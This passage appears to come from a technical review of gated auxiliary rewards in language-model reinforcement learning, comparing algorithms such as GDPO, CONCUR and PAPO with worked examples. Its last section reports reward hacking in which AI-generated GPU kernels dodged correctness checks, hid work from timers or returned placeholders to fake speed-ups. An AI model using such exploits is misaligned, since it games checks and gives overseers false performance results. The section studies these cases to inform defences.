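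| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, average of four tests | Qwen3-4B, average of four tests | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 25.9 | 38.6 | 55.3 |
| majority answer only | 25.5 | 39.6 | 60.0 |
| with random scores | 26.0 | not tested | not tested |
| with confidence | 27.5 | 37.8 | 52.7 |
| with uncertainty pattern | 27.6 | 39.6 | 55.3 |

Both secondary scores helped the smaller model. On the three tests it had not trained on, adding the uncertainty score gained 1.22 points over the majority reward alone, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.25 to 2.85) includes zero. The gain over random scores was almost the same, and its interval also includes zero.

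On the larger model, neither score improved the average. Accuracy on the training problems was 60.0% with the majority reward alone, 55.3% with the uncertainty score added and 52.7% with the confidence score added. The largest gap is about two problems out of 30, so it may be chance. The gate only guarantees that no minority answer outscores a majority answer in the same group, so the model may still have become less accurate. One possible cause is the secondary score's strong influence in unanimous groups, mentioned earlier.

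## When all responses pass and the secondary reward decides

On an easy prompt, every response in a group may be correct. All of them then receive the maximum primary reward and pass the gate, so the gate has no effect and the auxiliary reward alone determines the advantages. Standardising scales any differences in the auxiliary reward to a standard deviation of one, however small they are.

Leng and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of eight responses. They use GDPO, which standardises each reward before adding the two together, and give both rewards a weight of 1. In the first group, all eight responses are correct, and one has an auxiliary score 0.01 lower than the other seven. That response is 0.00875 below the group mean and the standard deviation is 0.00354, so its advantage is about −2.47. A gap of 0.5 would give the same advantage, because the standard deviation grows in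 proportion to the gap.

In the second group, four responses are correct with a full auxiliary score and four are wrong. The gate gives the wrong ones an auxiliary score of 0, so each of the two rewards contributes −0.94, and each wrong response has an advantage of about −1.87. GDPO's last step rescales the whole batch and does not change this comparison. If the auxiliary reward measures speed, training therefore penalizes a trivial delay in a correct program more than it penalizes an error.

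Part of the contrast comes from rarity, because one group has a single delayed response and the other has several wrong ones. Under GDPO, a single wrong response among seven correct ones would get −4.95, twice the penalty for the delay. GRPO, which standardises the total, gives −2.47 to either a lone delayed response or a lone wrong one, and −0.94 to each wrong response in the evenly split group. A smaller weight on speed reduces the penalty for the delay under GDPO but not under GRPO, where the weight cancels out when only speed varies.

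### Answers to easy prompts become too short

Li and colleagues show that in an all-correct group, their length factor gives longer-than-average responses a negative advantage no matter how weak the penalty is. They make the same claim about groups where nearly all responses are correct, but it does not always hold there, because a single wrong response lowers the group mean, and a weak enough penalty then leaves every correct response with a positive advantage. Their remedy is to drop all-correct groups from training, so that length matters only in groups where quality also varies.

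Results in *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The researchers trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,470 competition problems, and one baseline was GRPO with a linear length penalty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the penalty cut one model's responses from 1,683 tokens to 421 and its accuracy from 81.2% to 76.1%. The other model's responses fell from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%. On the harder MATH500, each model lost at most one percentage point. Accuracy fell most on the easiest test for both models, although the researchers did not measure how many training groups contained only correct responses.

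Li and colleagues give an example of such an answer, from a small model they trained with Arora and Zanette's length reward. The model had to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90° counter-clockwise around the origin. It wrote one line of incorrect trigonometry and answered −2i. Finding the right answer, −2 + 7i, takes only a multiplication by i.

### When a worse response outranks a better one

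Graded quality causes a separate problem that does not depend on the ceiling. When two responses both pass, a faster one can outrank a better one. In the following group of four responses, the threshold is 0.5 and both rewards have a weight of 1.

| Response | Quality | Speed | Standardised speed | GDPO total | Speed after CONCUR | CONCUR total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.17 | −0.61 | −1.78 |
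| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.22 | −1.72 | −0.61 | −1.11 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 2.06 | 0.61 | 1.45 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 1.45 |

GDPO ranks A above B although A's quality is lower. The raw total is already higher for A (1.3) than for B (1.0), so standardising does not cause this. Algorithms that leave out the standard deviation have the same problem.

CONCUR, Leng and colleagues' own algorithm, changes only the auxiliary scores, replacing the standardised scores with the closest ones that meet two constraints. Under the order constraint, a higher-quality response may not have a lower auxiliary score than a lower-quality one. A and B violate this, so both receive the average of their scores, −0.61. Under the ceiling constraint, all responses with the maximum primary reward must have equal auxiliary scores, so C and D both receive 0.61. B then has a higher total than A, and C and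 D tie.

The same procedure yields two measures of how much an auxiliary reward differs from the primary one. The squares of the standardised speeds above add up to 3. The order constraint reduces this sum to 2.25, and the ceiling constraint then reduces it to 1.5. A quarter of the auxiliary signal conflicts with the order of quality, another quarter only separates responses at the ceiling, and half remains after both constraints.

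Leng and colleagues measured these shares while training a 4-billion-parameter model with GDPO. In writing, the length reward's share against the order rose from 29% to 60%. They calculate that an auxiliary score unrelated to quality would have a share of about 75% in a group of eight responses that all differ in quality. The length reward therefore moved most of the way towards being unrelated to writing quality. In math, where correctness is pass-or-fail, the share against the order is zero, and 19% of the signal only separated correct responses from one another.

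CONCUR has two variants. CONCUR-T always applies both constraints. CONCUR-A lifts the ceiling constraint for an auxiliary reward if its rankings of passing responses have so far agreed with the primary reward's more often than they have disagreed, because such a reward may also detect quality differences at the ceiling, where the primary reward cannot. In math, the primary reward is pass-or-fail correctness, which gives all passing responses the same score, so both variants always keep the ceiling constraint.

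### Results on four tasks

Leng and colleagues trained three models, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math, code, instruction following and writing. Each run took 300 steps, with 512 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The gate opened at one half, and every task had a length reward. The reference length was usually the average length of the untrained model's fully correct responses to the prompt. Writing had a second gated auxiliary reward, a score from a reward model.

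They first compared GDPO with and without the gated auxiliary rewards on the 4-billion-parameter model. Dropping these rewards raised the math score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. The next table gives this model's scores by task, followed by each model's average over 15 tests.

| Training method | Math | Code | Instructions | Writing | Average, Qwen3-4B | Average, Qwen3-8B | Average, OLMo-3-7B |
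|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.6 | 59.3 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 54.7 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, no division by the standard deviation | 40.9 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 53.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| GDPO | 41.3 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 62.3 | 54.3 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| GDPO, auxiliary weights halved | 43.3 | 59.1 | 68.6 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 55.7 |
| GDPO, gated auxiliaries dropped | 49.2 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
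| CONCUR, order constraint only | 42.2 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| CONCUR-T | 48.8 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.1 |
| CONCUR-A | 49.5 | 59.7 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 59.4 |

On all three models, both variants had a higher average than GDPO without the auxiliary rewards and all seven existing algorithms in the comparison. The order constraint alone raised the writing score by at least 4.5 points over GDPO on every model. Adding the ceiling constraint in CONCUR-T raised the math score by at least 6.6 points. Six of the 15 tests are in math, so gains there count heavily in the average.

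Some of the math gain may come from allowing the models to reason for longer than they did before training, so the gain does not measure how much harm the all-correct groups had done. Those groups made up only about 16% of the math groups in the last 20 steps of the GDPO run. The ceiling constraint also equalises correct responses in groups that contain errors, so it removes every incentive to prefer a shorter correct answer. The average length score of correct math responses fell under both variants, which means that more of them exceeded the reference length. On the 4-billion-parameter model, that score had risen under GDPO.

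The evidence for better writing is also weaker than the table suggests, because the judge model that scored these tests also scored responses during training. When a second judge from another model family scored the same texts, CONCUR-T's lead over GDPO on the 4-billion-parameter model shrank from 6.3 points to 2.2. On the OLMo model, the second judge scored five of the existing algorithms higher than either variant.

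CONCUR-A's test for lifting the constraint proved too lenient for the 8-billion-parameter model in code. The length reward agreed with the primary reward's ordering only about one percentage point more often than it reversed it. With many comparisons, a margin that small passes the test, so CONCUR-A lifted the constraint at almost every step and scored 2.4 points below CONCUR-T. Leng and colleagues recommend CONCUR-T as the default partly for this reason.

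The order constraint also has no tolerance. A quality difference of 0.01 outranks any difference in speed, even if the 0.01 is only noise in a judge's score. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint is wrong for designers who would let speed decide between responses of nearly equal quality.

### Ranking only the correct responses

Other researchers take the opposite view, that an auxiliary reward should distinguish between correct responses because the primary reward cannot. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's score for the quality of mathematical reasoning as the auxiliary reward. It standardises correctness over the whole group and the judge's score over the correct responses only, then adds the two. With pass-or-fail correctness, this keeps the auxiliary differences among correct responses, which CONCUR removes, and drops the auxiliary difference between correct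 and wrong responses, which CONCUR keeps.

Tan and colleagues argue that training on correctness alone runs out of groups that provide a learning signal. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%. With their method, the zero-advantage share stayed at about 44% and accuracy reached 51.3%. They report higher average scores than the baseline for all five models they trained.

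An ordinary gate, which multiplies correctness by the judge's score, reached only 46.7%. Tan and colleagues partly attribute this to all-correct groups with similar judge scores, where they say the advantages stay close to zero. But their judge gives only 0, 0.5 or 1, so the scores in such a group are either equal or clearly different, and in both cases the product gives the same advantages as their method. The difference must arise in groups that also contain errors. If four of eight responses are correct and two of those four have flawed reasoning (scored 0.5 instead of 1), the gap in advantage between sound and flawed solutions is 1.1 with the product and 1.7 with their method.

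The choice of auxiliary reward also mattered. When Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's score with a score based on length, still standardised among correct responses only, accuracy peaked at 47.0% and ended at 40.5%. Random scores did worse than correctness alone. Leng and colleagues also tested this method with their own auxiliary rewards, and it had the lowest math score of the seven existing algorithms on all three models. Ranking correct responses thus seems to help when the ranking reflects better reasoning. The judge's score is then a finer measure of the main objective, while length measures an additional goal.

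Because the method standardises the auxiliary scores a second time, it can also undo the gate's guarantee. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct and only one of the 12 has flawed reasoning. That response gets an advantage of about −2.62, lower than the −1.68 for each wrong response. With groups of eight, which Tan and colleagues used, a correct response always gets a higher advantage than a wrong one when the rewards are weighted equally.

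In Peng and colleagues' method, brevity is the goal. They compare the lengths of correct responses only with each other and subtract the result from the accuracy advantage:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta\,\frac{n}{N}\left(\ell_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \ell_j\right)$$

Here *n* of the *N* responses are correct, the sum runs over the other correct responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The length score ℓ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for longer responses. Wrong responses have no length term. The factor *n*/*N* makes the penalty weak on hard prompts and gives it full strength in all-correct groups, where CONCUR's ceiling constraint removes it.

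Peng and colleagues justify this design by arguing that a fixed penalty is too strong for hard problems and too weak for easy ones. They also argue that wrong responses, which receive no length penalty, distort the group mean and make correct responses look too long. But this distortion lowers the scores of all correct responses equally relative to the mean, so it does not change the differences between them. It comes from setting the penalty to zero on failure, the flaw described earlier, and giving failures the maximum penalty would also correct it.

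On one of the two models, their method averaged 68.5% accuracy over four tests with 4,908 tokens per response, compared with 68.1% and 6,061 tokens when they trained on correctness alone. On the other, it averaged 72.2% with 3,095 tokens, compared with 72.5% and 4,182. Without the factor *n*/*N*, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, a drop of about one and a half of its 30 problems. These results show that rewarding brevity among correct responses can save many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

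### The same test with running time

Suppose a designer wants fast programs and correctness is pass-or-fail. In a group of eight correct programs, seven run at the same speed and one is slower. The table shows the slow program's advantage for a small and a large gap in speed score. The last column shows the advantage of each wrong program in a group with four wrong programs and four correct ones of equal speed. The methods scale their advantages differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

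| Method | Speed score lower by 0.01 | Speed score lower by 0.5 | Each wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCUR-T | 0 | 0 | −1.87 |
| Tan and colleagues' rule | −2.47 | −2.47 | −0.94 |
| Peng and colleagues' rule, β = 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.57 |
| GRPO, no division by the standard deviation | −0.009 | −0.44 | −1.00 |

CONCUR-T protects correctness but does not reward faster working programs more than slower ones, even in groups with errors, where all working programs get the same advantage. Speed then affects only how strongly the group counts in the update. CONCUR-A behaves the same way here. If correctness were measured as the share of tests passed, CONCUR-A could restore the speed ranking among fully working programs, but only if faster programs also tended to pass more tests. Programs that skip work, however, are often faster and pass fewer tests.

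The rules of Tan and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues reward speed, but they penalize a negligible delay as much as a serious one. Peng and colleagues' rule limits this penalty, because the length term can never exceed β. It still magnifies small differences, because it divides the lengths by their standard deviation before computing the length score, even though it doesn't divide the final advantage by the standard deviation. This is a problem for running times, which vary slightly even when the same program runs twice. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* rounds speed into steps, which removes most of these differences, although two nearly equal times can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary between steps.

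### Leaving out the standard deviation

Only the last row of the table distinguishes a small delay from a large one. Without the division, an advantage is the reward minus the group mean, so a difference of 0.01 remains small and the weight on speed still controls how much speed matters, even when every response is correct.

Arora and Zanette saw accuracy fall sharply when they divided, which supports this remedy. Leng and colleagues' results are less favourable. Leaving out the division changed GRPO's math score by −0.7, +1.9 and +2.4 points on their three models, and its overall average by −1.7, +0.2 and +0.7. On every model, the math score stayed more than six points below that of GDPO without the auxiliary rewards.

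The size of their length reward may explain why the remedy helped so little. In math, a correct response within the reference length earns 2 in total, a correct one twice that length earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0, so excess length can lower the reward by half as much as an error does. Leaving out the division stops small differences from growing, but it doesn't reduce one that is already this large. They tested the undivided version only with full weights, so we can't tell from their results how it would work with a small weight on length.

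Leaving out the division also reduces the emphasis on hard prompts. With correctness as the only reward, a single correct response among eight normally gets 2.6 times the advantage of a correct response in an evenly split group. Without the division, the ratio is 1.75. A compromise would be to divide by the standard deviation or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. Tan and colleagues' formula already has this form, with a tiny minimum that only prevents division by zero. With a minimum of 0.1, the advantage for a gap of 0.01 in an all-correct group would shrink from −2.47 to −0.09, while a gap of 0.5 would still give −2.47.

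Neither change prevents a worse response from outranking a better one when quality is graded. In the earlier group of four, A outranks B at any weight on speed above 0.25, and B ranks first at any weight below that. Without the division, a smaller weight also keeps speed from dominating in groups where every response is at the ceiling.

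## Where to set the quality bar

Raising the bar on a graded quality score leaves fewer groups in which every response passes. But if the bar is too high, hardly any response passes, and the secondary reward provides almost no training signal. If the bar is too low, the model can gain more reward by increasing speed than by improving quality further.

### When hardly any response passes

If each response to a prompt passes independently with probability *p*, a group of eight contains at least one passing response with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. One passing response is enough to teach the model about correctness, but the group needs at least two to teach it to prefer faster passing responses.

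| Pass rate | Groups with at least one pass | Groups with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 34% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% |
| 30% | 94% | 74% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 96% |

The harm from setting the bar too high depends on whether the primary reward is graded or pass-or-fail. A graded reward still ranks the failing responses, so the model can improve towards the bar before the speed reward applies. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every response fails.

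Verma warns that gating stops reward hacking but can recreate a cold start, in which almost every response scores zero. The search agent avoided this because its F1 score gave partial credit often enough for a fair share of responses to pass the gate. For harder tasks, Verma recommends starting with supervised training on worked examples, giving partial credit, or using a curriculum that begins with easier prompts.

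For long tasks such as filling in a web form, Verma also suggests keeping some rewards outside the gate. The model is rewarded for valid tool calls, safe actions and avoiding loops even when it fails the task. It is rewarded for progress only when a program confirms it, for instance by checking that a field holds the right value, not just that the model clicked on it. Rewards for efficiency stay behind the gate, which is soft at first and becomes hard once the model sometimes succeeds. This is design advice, not an experimental result, and an ungated reward can still crowd out the task, as the format reward did in Lin and colleagues' medical agent.

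The curriculum has the best experimental support. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) start from the probability that a group of *G* responses is all correct or all wrong, $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is lowest when the pass rate $p$ is one half. They trained a small second model to predict, from the question alone, how much correctness would vary within its group, and chose the questions with the highest predictions. On over 3 million mathematics problems, five models ended 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO, and reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps. These runs had no auxiliary reward, but the same selection should help a gate, since medium-difficulty prompts rarely produce groups in which every response fails or every response passes.

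Lowering the bar also raises the pass rate, though not always smoothly. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of agents that write web interfaces, marks a task as complete when a large enough share of its criteria pass. The average success rate of five models was 58.2% with a threshold of 0.75, 50.9% with 0.80 and 44.9% with 0.90. At 0.90, 99.1% of the core tasks required every criterion to pass, because a task with fewer than ten equally weighted criteria cannot miss one and still reach 90%. Moving such a bar from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore changes almost nothing, but a small move past a score that many tasks can get can change the pass rate considerably.

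### Settling just above the bar

Above the bar, the reward is *q* + *w* · *s*. Suppose that improving quality by a small amount δ costs *k*δ of speed. The reward then changes by

$$\delta - w k \delta = \delta\,(1 - wk)$$

so further quality lowers the reward whenever *w* is greater than 1/*k*. If this holds all the way from the bar upwards, the best passing response has a quality of exactly *t*. If each gain in quality costs more speed than the last, the best response lies higher, at the point where *k* reaches 1/*w*.

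For example, suppose the bar is 0.7 and the fastest possible response of quality *q* has a speed of 0.9 − 3(*q* − 0.7). Then *k* is 3, and any weight on speed above 1/3 gives the highest reward at the bar. At a weight of 0.5, the fastest response with quality 0.7 earns 1.15, and the fastest perfect response earns 1.00.

Under GDPO, the effective weight on speed is *w* times the standard deviation of quality divided by the standard deviation of speed. If most responses gather just above the bar, quality varies less and this weight falls, which works against settling there.

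The formula implies that quality will settle at the threshold, but this has not been established. A direct test would track the quality scores of passing responses and look for a growing cluster just above the threshold. The closest published result is the chat experiment of Li and colleagues, but their rule penalised only responses above the threshold, so it tested something different. In *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, quality rose slightly with a gate and a fixed budget. This does not fit the prediction, but the budget was one-sided, which removes much of the incentive to settle.

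### A noisy judge near the bar

A judge model's score contains error, so a response near the bar passes or fails partly by chance. Suppose the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the bar is 0.7, the weight is 0.5 and the lowest speed score is 0. A response with speed 0.9 then earns 0.45 for speed if it passes and nothing if it fails. Its expected payment is

$$0.45 \cdot \Phi\!\left(\frac{q - 0.7}{0.05}\right)$$

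where *q* is now the true quality and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| True quality | Chance of passing | Expected payment for speed | Payment with an exact judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 16% | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 42% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 58% | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 84% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 98% | 0.44 | 0.45 |

On average, noise in the judge's scores turns the hard gate into a soft one whose width depends on the judge's error. But each response still gets either the full secondary reward or none of it. If two equally fast responses have true qualities of 0.69 and 0.71, the worse one passes while the better one fails about 18% of the time, and training then reinforces the worse one.

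Noise also makes the expected reward higher somewhat above the bar than exactly at it, because a response at the bar loses its speed reward half the time. In the example with *k* = 3 and a weight of 0.5, the true quality with the highest expected reward rises from 0.70 to about 0.79. A margin above the bar helps in the same way when a model cannot precisely control the quality of its responses.

Averaging four independent judgments of each response would halve the error, but different judge models tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, cites a finding that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Averaging all nine would therefore cut the error by only about 30%, rather than the two thirds expected from nine independent judges.

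The same threshold can also be stricter or looser depending on the judge. *Not Worth Another Token* (2026), a study of research agents, found that absolute quality scores for the same reports varied substantially between judges, so a designer who replaces the judge has to set the bar again. Strictness can also vary with the prompt and the model being scored. One checker in the survey rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong responses it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model that produced them grew stronger.

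### False passes and false failures

Raising the bar reduces false passes, which are bad responses that the checker accepts, and increases false failures, which are good responses that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi summarise a checker by

$$J = 1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-failure rate}$$

where the first rate is a share of the bad responses and the second a share of the good ones. If errors depend on nothing except whether a response is good, the average difference in reward between good and bad responses shrinks by the factor *J*. Training slows as *J* approaches zero and goes in the wrong direction below it.

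*J* gives the two errors equal weight, but experiments suggest that they are not equally harmful. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained models to write code using deliberately corrupted test results and found that false passes often did more damage than false failures at the same *J*. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison at *J* = 0.3 in which the final score was 14.6 with mostly false passes, 16.0 with mostly false failures, and 20.8 with no errors.

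A gate adds another reason to avoid false passes, since a bad response that passes also gets the speed reward. Two scorers from the survey illustrate this, though the studies measured them on different data, so their results aren't directly comparable. The strict scorer passed 2.0% of bad responses and rejected 39.2% of good ones, while the lenient scorer passed 33.6% and rejected 16.2%. Their *J* values are fairly close, at 0.59 and 0.50. But if only one response in eight is good, 74% of the responses that pass the lenient scorer and get the speed reward are bad, compared with 19% for the strict one.

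On such prompts, the strict scorer would pass only about 9% of all responses, so just 17% of groups of eight would contain at least two passes, rising to 45% for groups of 16. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) describes a similar choice in screening machine-written exam questions. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unusable questions passed only 42% of the usable ones, which may still be acceptable when writing more questions costs far less than evaluating them. For a gate, this favours a strict bar if sampling takes little compute, and a more lenient one if good responses are already rare and extra samples take a lot of compute.

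Lenient checks can be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models with test suites that accepted some wrong programs but still separated right from wrong on average. False passes did not become more common in any family, and in one they declined. This evidence applies only partly to a gated speed reward. Without a speed reward, a wrong program that passes earns the same as a correct program, but with a speed reward it earns more if skipping work makes it faster.

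Error rates measured before training are also an incomplete guide. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the effect of a checker's errors depends on which responses it misjudges as well as how many. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous than random ones.

### Bars that depend on the prompt

Some designs switch the auxiliary reward on for a whole prompt once the model answers that prompt reliably. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, penalised length only in groups whose share of correct responses reached a threshold τ. They trained with a prefix stating that the reasoning was finished, so the model answered at once unless it resumed reasoning by itself. The reward was

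$$R = q - \alpha \cdot o$$

where *o* runs from 0 for a response as short as the shortest correct one in its group to 1 for a response at least 2,048 tokens longer. The strength α is zero below the threshold and then rises with the group's accuracy to a maximum of 0.5.

The penalty also applies to wrong answers in groups above the threshold, so their rewards can still differ by length. But a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one, because a correct answer earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.

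Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at five thresholds. The table gives accuracy, with the mean number of tokens in brackets.

| Threshold | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.7 (5,894) | 69.3 (3,098) | 85.1 (1,463) | 45.5 (3,243) |
| 25% | 40.6 (5,990) | 69.7 (3,214) | 85.9 (1,483) | 45.4 (3,250) |
| 50% | 38.5 (6,311) | 70.3 (3,330) | 86.4 (1,518) | 46.2 (3,395) |
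| 75% | 44.1 (7,960) | 71.5 (3,430) | 86.6 (1,581) | 47.6 (3,507) |
| 100% | 43.3 (7,148) | 73.2 (3,911) | 87.3 (1,613) | 48.0 (4,117) |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 100% increased average accuracy by about three points and the number of tokens by 23%. The AIME scores vary irregularly, as expected with 30 problems, but scores on the other three tests rise almost steadily. The penalty's strength grew with accuracy, so it was weak on hard prompts even at a 0% threshold, and the experiment has no run with a constant penalty. A higher threshold also reduces the overall pressure on length, so a smaller maximum penalty at a low threshold might have given the same accuracy and length. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that the best threshold may differ between tasks.

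With a threshold of 100%, length counts only in groups where every response is correct, so correctness has no effect on the advantages in those groups. A threshold just below 100% has a similar problem. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for the Metis-1.6 model, describes a length reward that turns on for all responses to a prompt at once. It then gives 1 to correct responses up to the median length of the correct ones, 0.5 to longer correct ones and 0 to wrong ones. Once more than two thirds of a group is correct, the group mean exceeds 0.5 and every longer correct response has a negative advantage. In a model trained on mathematics and science, this made correct derivations longer than about 1,240 tokens less likely. If longer correct responses received 0.9 instead, they would have a negative advantage in groups of 16 only when all 16 responses were correct.

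*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also applies its length reward only to prompts on which the model's accuracy exceeds a threshold, but gives it only to correct responses. This shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers considerably with little change in accuracy.

### Bars that move during training

The bar can also move with the model's overall accuracy. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called Short-RL that can switch off its length penalty whenever accuracy on the current batch drops. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *AALC*, use accuracy on a separate validation set instead. They argue that a fixed target is impractical because nobody knows in advance how accurate the model will become.

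Their target starts at 100% and moves a tenth of the way towards the best validation accuracy so far at each update. If the model sets a new record above the target, the target jumps to it. The length reward is

$$1 - \min\!\left(\left(\frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{target}}\right)^{128},\; \frac{\text{length}}{\text{maximum length}}\right)$$

The exponent makes this nearly a hard gate. At 90% of the target, the first term is about one millionth, so all but the very shortest responses get the same length reward. The term rises to 0.28 at 99% of the target and 1 at the target. If the best accuracy stays at 73%, the gate remains almost shut for about 30 updates. If accuracy later falls from 73% to 71%, the first term drops to 0.03 and the gate nearly closes again.

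With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.9% on the MATH problems with 288 tokens per response, compared with 73.0% and 395 tokens when correctness was the only reward. A second schedule, which adds a shrinking margin to the best accuracy so far, gave similar results. Li, Luo and colleagues did not compare either schedule with a fixed target, so the benefit of moving the bar is unknown.

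A gate on the whole model's accuracy also doesn't guarantee that any single response is correct, so once it opens, a short wrong answer earns the length reward too. The weight on length in these runs was 10⁻⁶, so the length reward hardly mattered in groups with both correct and wrong answers. In groups that were all correct or all wrong, standardising could still magnify it. Raising the weight to 10⁻⁵ lowered accuracy by about two points, while lowering it to 10⁻⁷ left responses long. The results are probably sensitive to such small weights because the small constant in the denominator of the advantage limits how far standardising can magnify a difference.

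## When the quality check itself is gamed

Random errors in a gate's quality check make the threshold less precise. Training can also make wrongly passed responses more common, because they earn the speed reward as well.

### A larger prize for passing

Suppose a model can approach a coding problem in two ways. An honest solution passes the tests 60% of the time and has a speed score of 0.3. A shortcut that skips part of the work passes a weak test 70% of the time and has a speed score of 1. With a hard gate, a reward of 1 for passing and *w* = 1, the expected rewards are

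$$\begin{aligned} \text{honest:}\quad & 0.6 \times (1 + 0.3) = 0.78 \\ \text{shortcut:}\quad & 0.7 \times (1 + 1) = 1.40 \end{aligned}$$

With correctness as the only reward, the shortcut would earn 0.70 and the alternative 0.60, so the weak test already favours the shortcut. Adding the speed reward widens the shortcut's lead from 0.10 to 0.62.

Adding a speed reward can also make a test too lenient, even if it was strict enough when only correctness was rewarded. If the shortcut passed only 50% of the time, rewarding correctness alone would favour the honest solution, but the gated reward would favour the shortcut at any *w* above 0.31. An exact check allows any *w*, but false passes limit how large *w* can be. At *w* = 1, the test has to catch at least 61% of shortcuts for the honest solution to earn the higher expected reward, compared with 40% without the speed reward.

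A plain sum does worse here, because the shortcut earns its speed reward even when it fails the check. With a 50% pass rate, the sum favours the shortcut at any *w* above 0.14. But the gate gives the model more reason to find shortcuts that pass, because it makes a false pass more valuable. If the model disguises the shortcut better and raises the shortcut's pass rate by ten percentage points, the expected reward rises by 0.1 under the sum and by 0.2 under the gate.

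### Programs that only looked fast

Researchers have documented this problem best in work on optimising kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Many of these researchers use KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a reference program written with the PyTorch library, and the model must write a kernel that produces the same output in less time. The speed-up is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's, and it usually counts only if the two outputs match on random inputs.

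In February 2025, Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups, and one found some kernels were bogus. According to the company's correction, included in an update to the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system kept the best-scoring kernels and asked language models to improve them, so selection by score was enough to produce false passes, even though Sakana AI had not trained a model on these scores.

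Seven months later, the company's researchers published a more careful account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. The two averages cover different tasks, so the difference does not show exactly how much of the speed-up was fake, but some kernels passed with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The tasks were partly at fault, because some had outputs so close to zero that the tolerance for rounding errors could hide a wrong result, and others had outputs that barely changed with the input.

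Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that runs each kernel with several input configurations and starting states and times it in more than one way. The largest speed-ups they report on this benchmark are about 2.5 times. Some kernels were still fast only for the input sizes the system had optimised them on.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with a variant of GRPO that rewarded speed-up and gave wrong output a score of 0. In the first version, 82 of the 250 resulting programs moved work to a part of the GPU that the timer did not monitor. The average speed-up appeared to be 18 times, although the computation was no faster.

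This exploit targets the auxiliary reward, not the quality check. A program can compute the right answer, pass the gate legitimately, and still receive a false speed score. The gate determines only whether speed counts, so it offers no protection if the timer is wrong. A timer is reliable only if the program being timed cannot alter its readings.

The model found other exploits. Some programs returned a placeholder and did the computation only when the checker inspected it, after the timer had stopped. Users of the published code, not the researchers, discovered this trick. Other programs shrank the problem or reused stored results that were sometimes close enough to correct to pass.

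Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for all the work to finish, and they now check that the output is a completed result. They test each program on 1,000 random inputs, up from five in earlier work. When a reward suddenly jumps, a second model inspects the code, using the three most similar known exploits as examples. They also limit each reward to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. That limit has little effect on a single false pass in a group, because GRPO standardises the rewards afterwards, which cancels the reduction.

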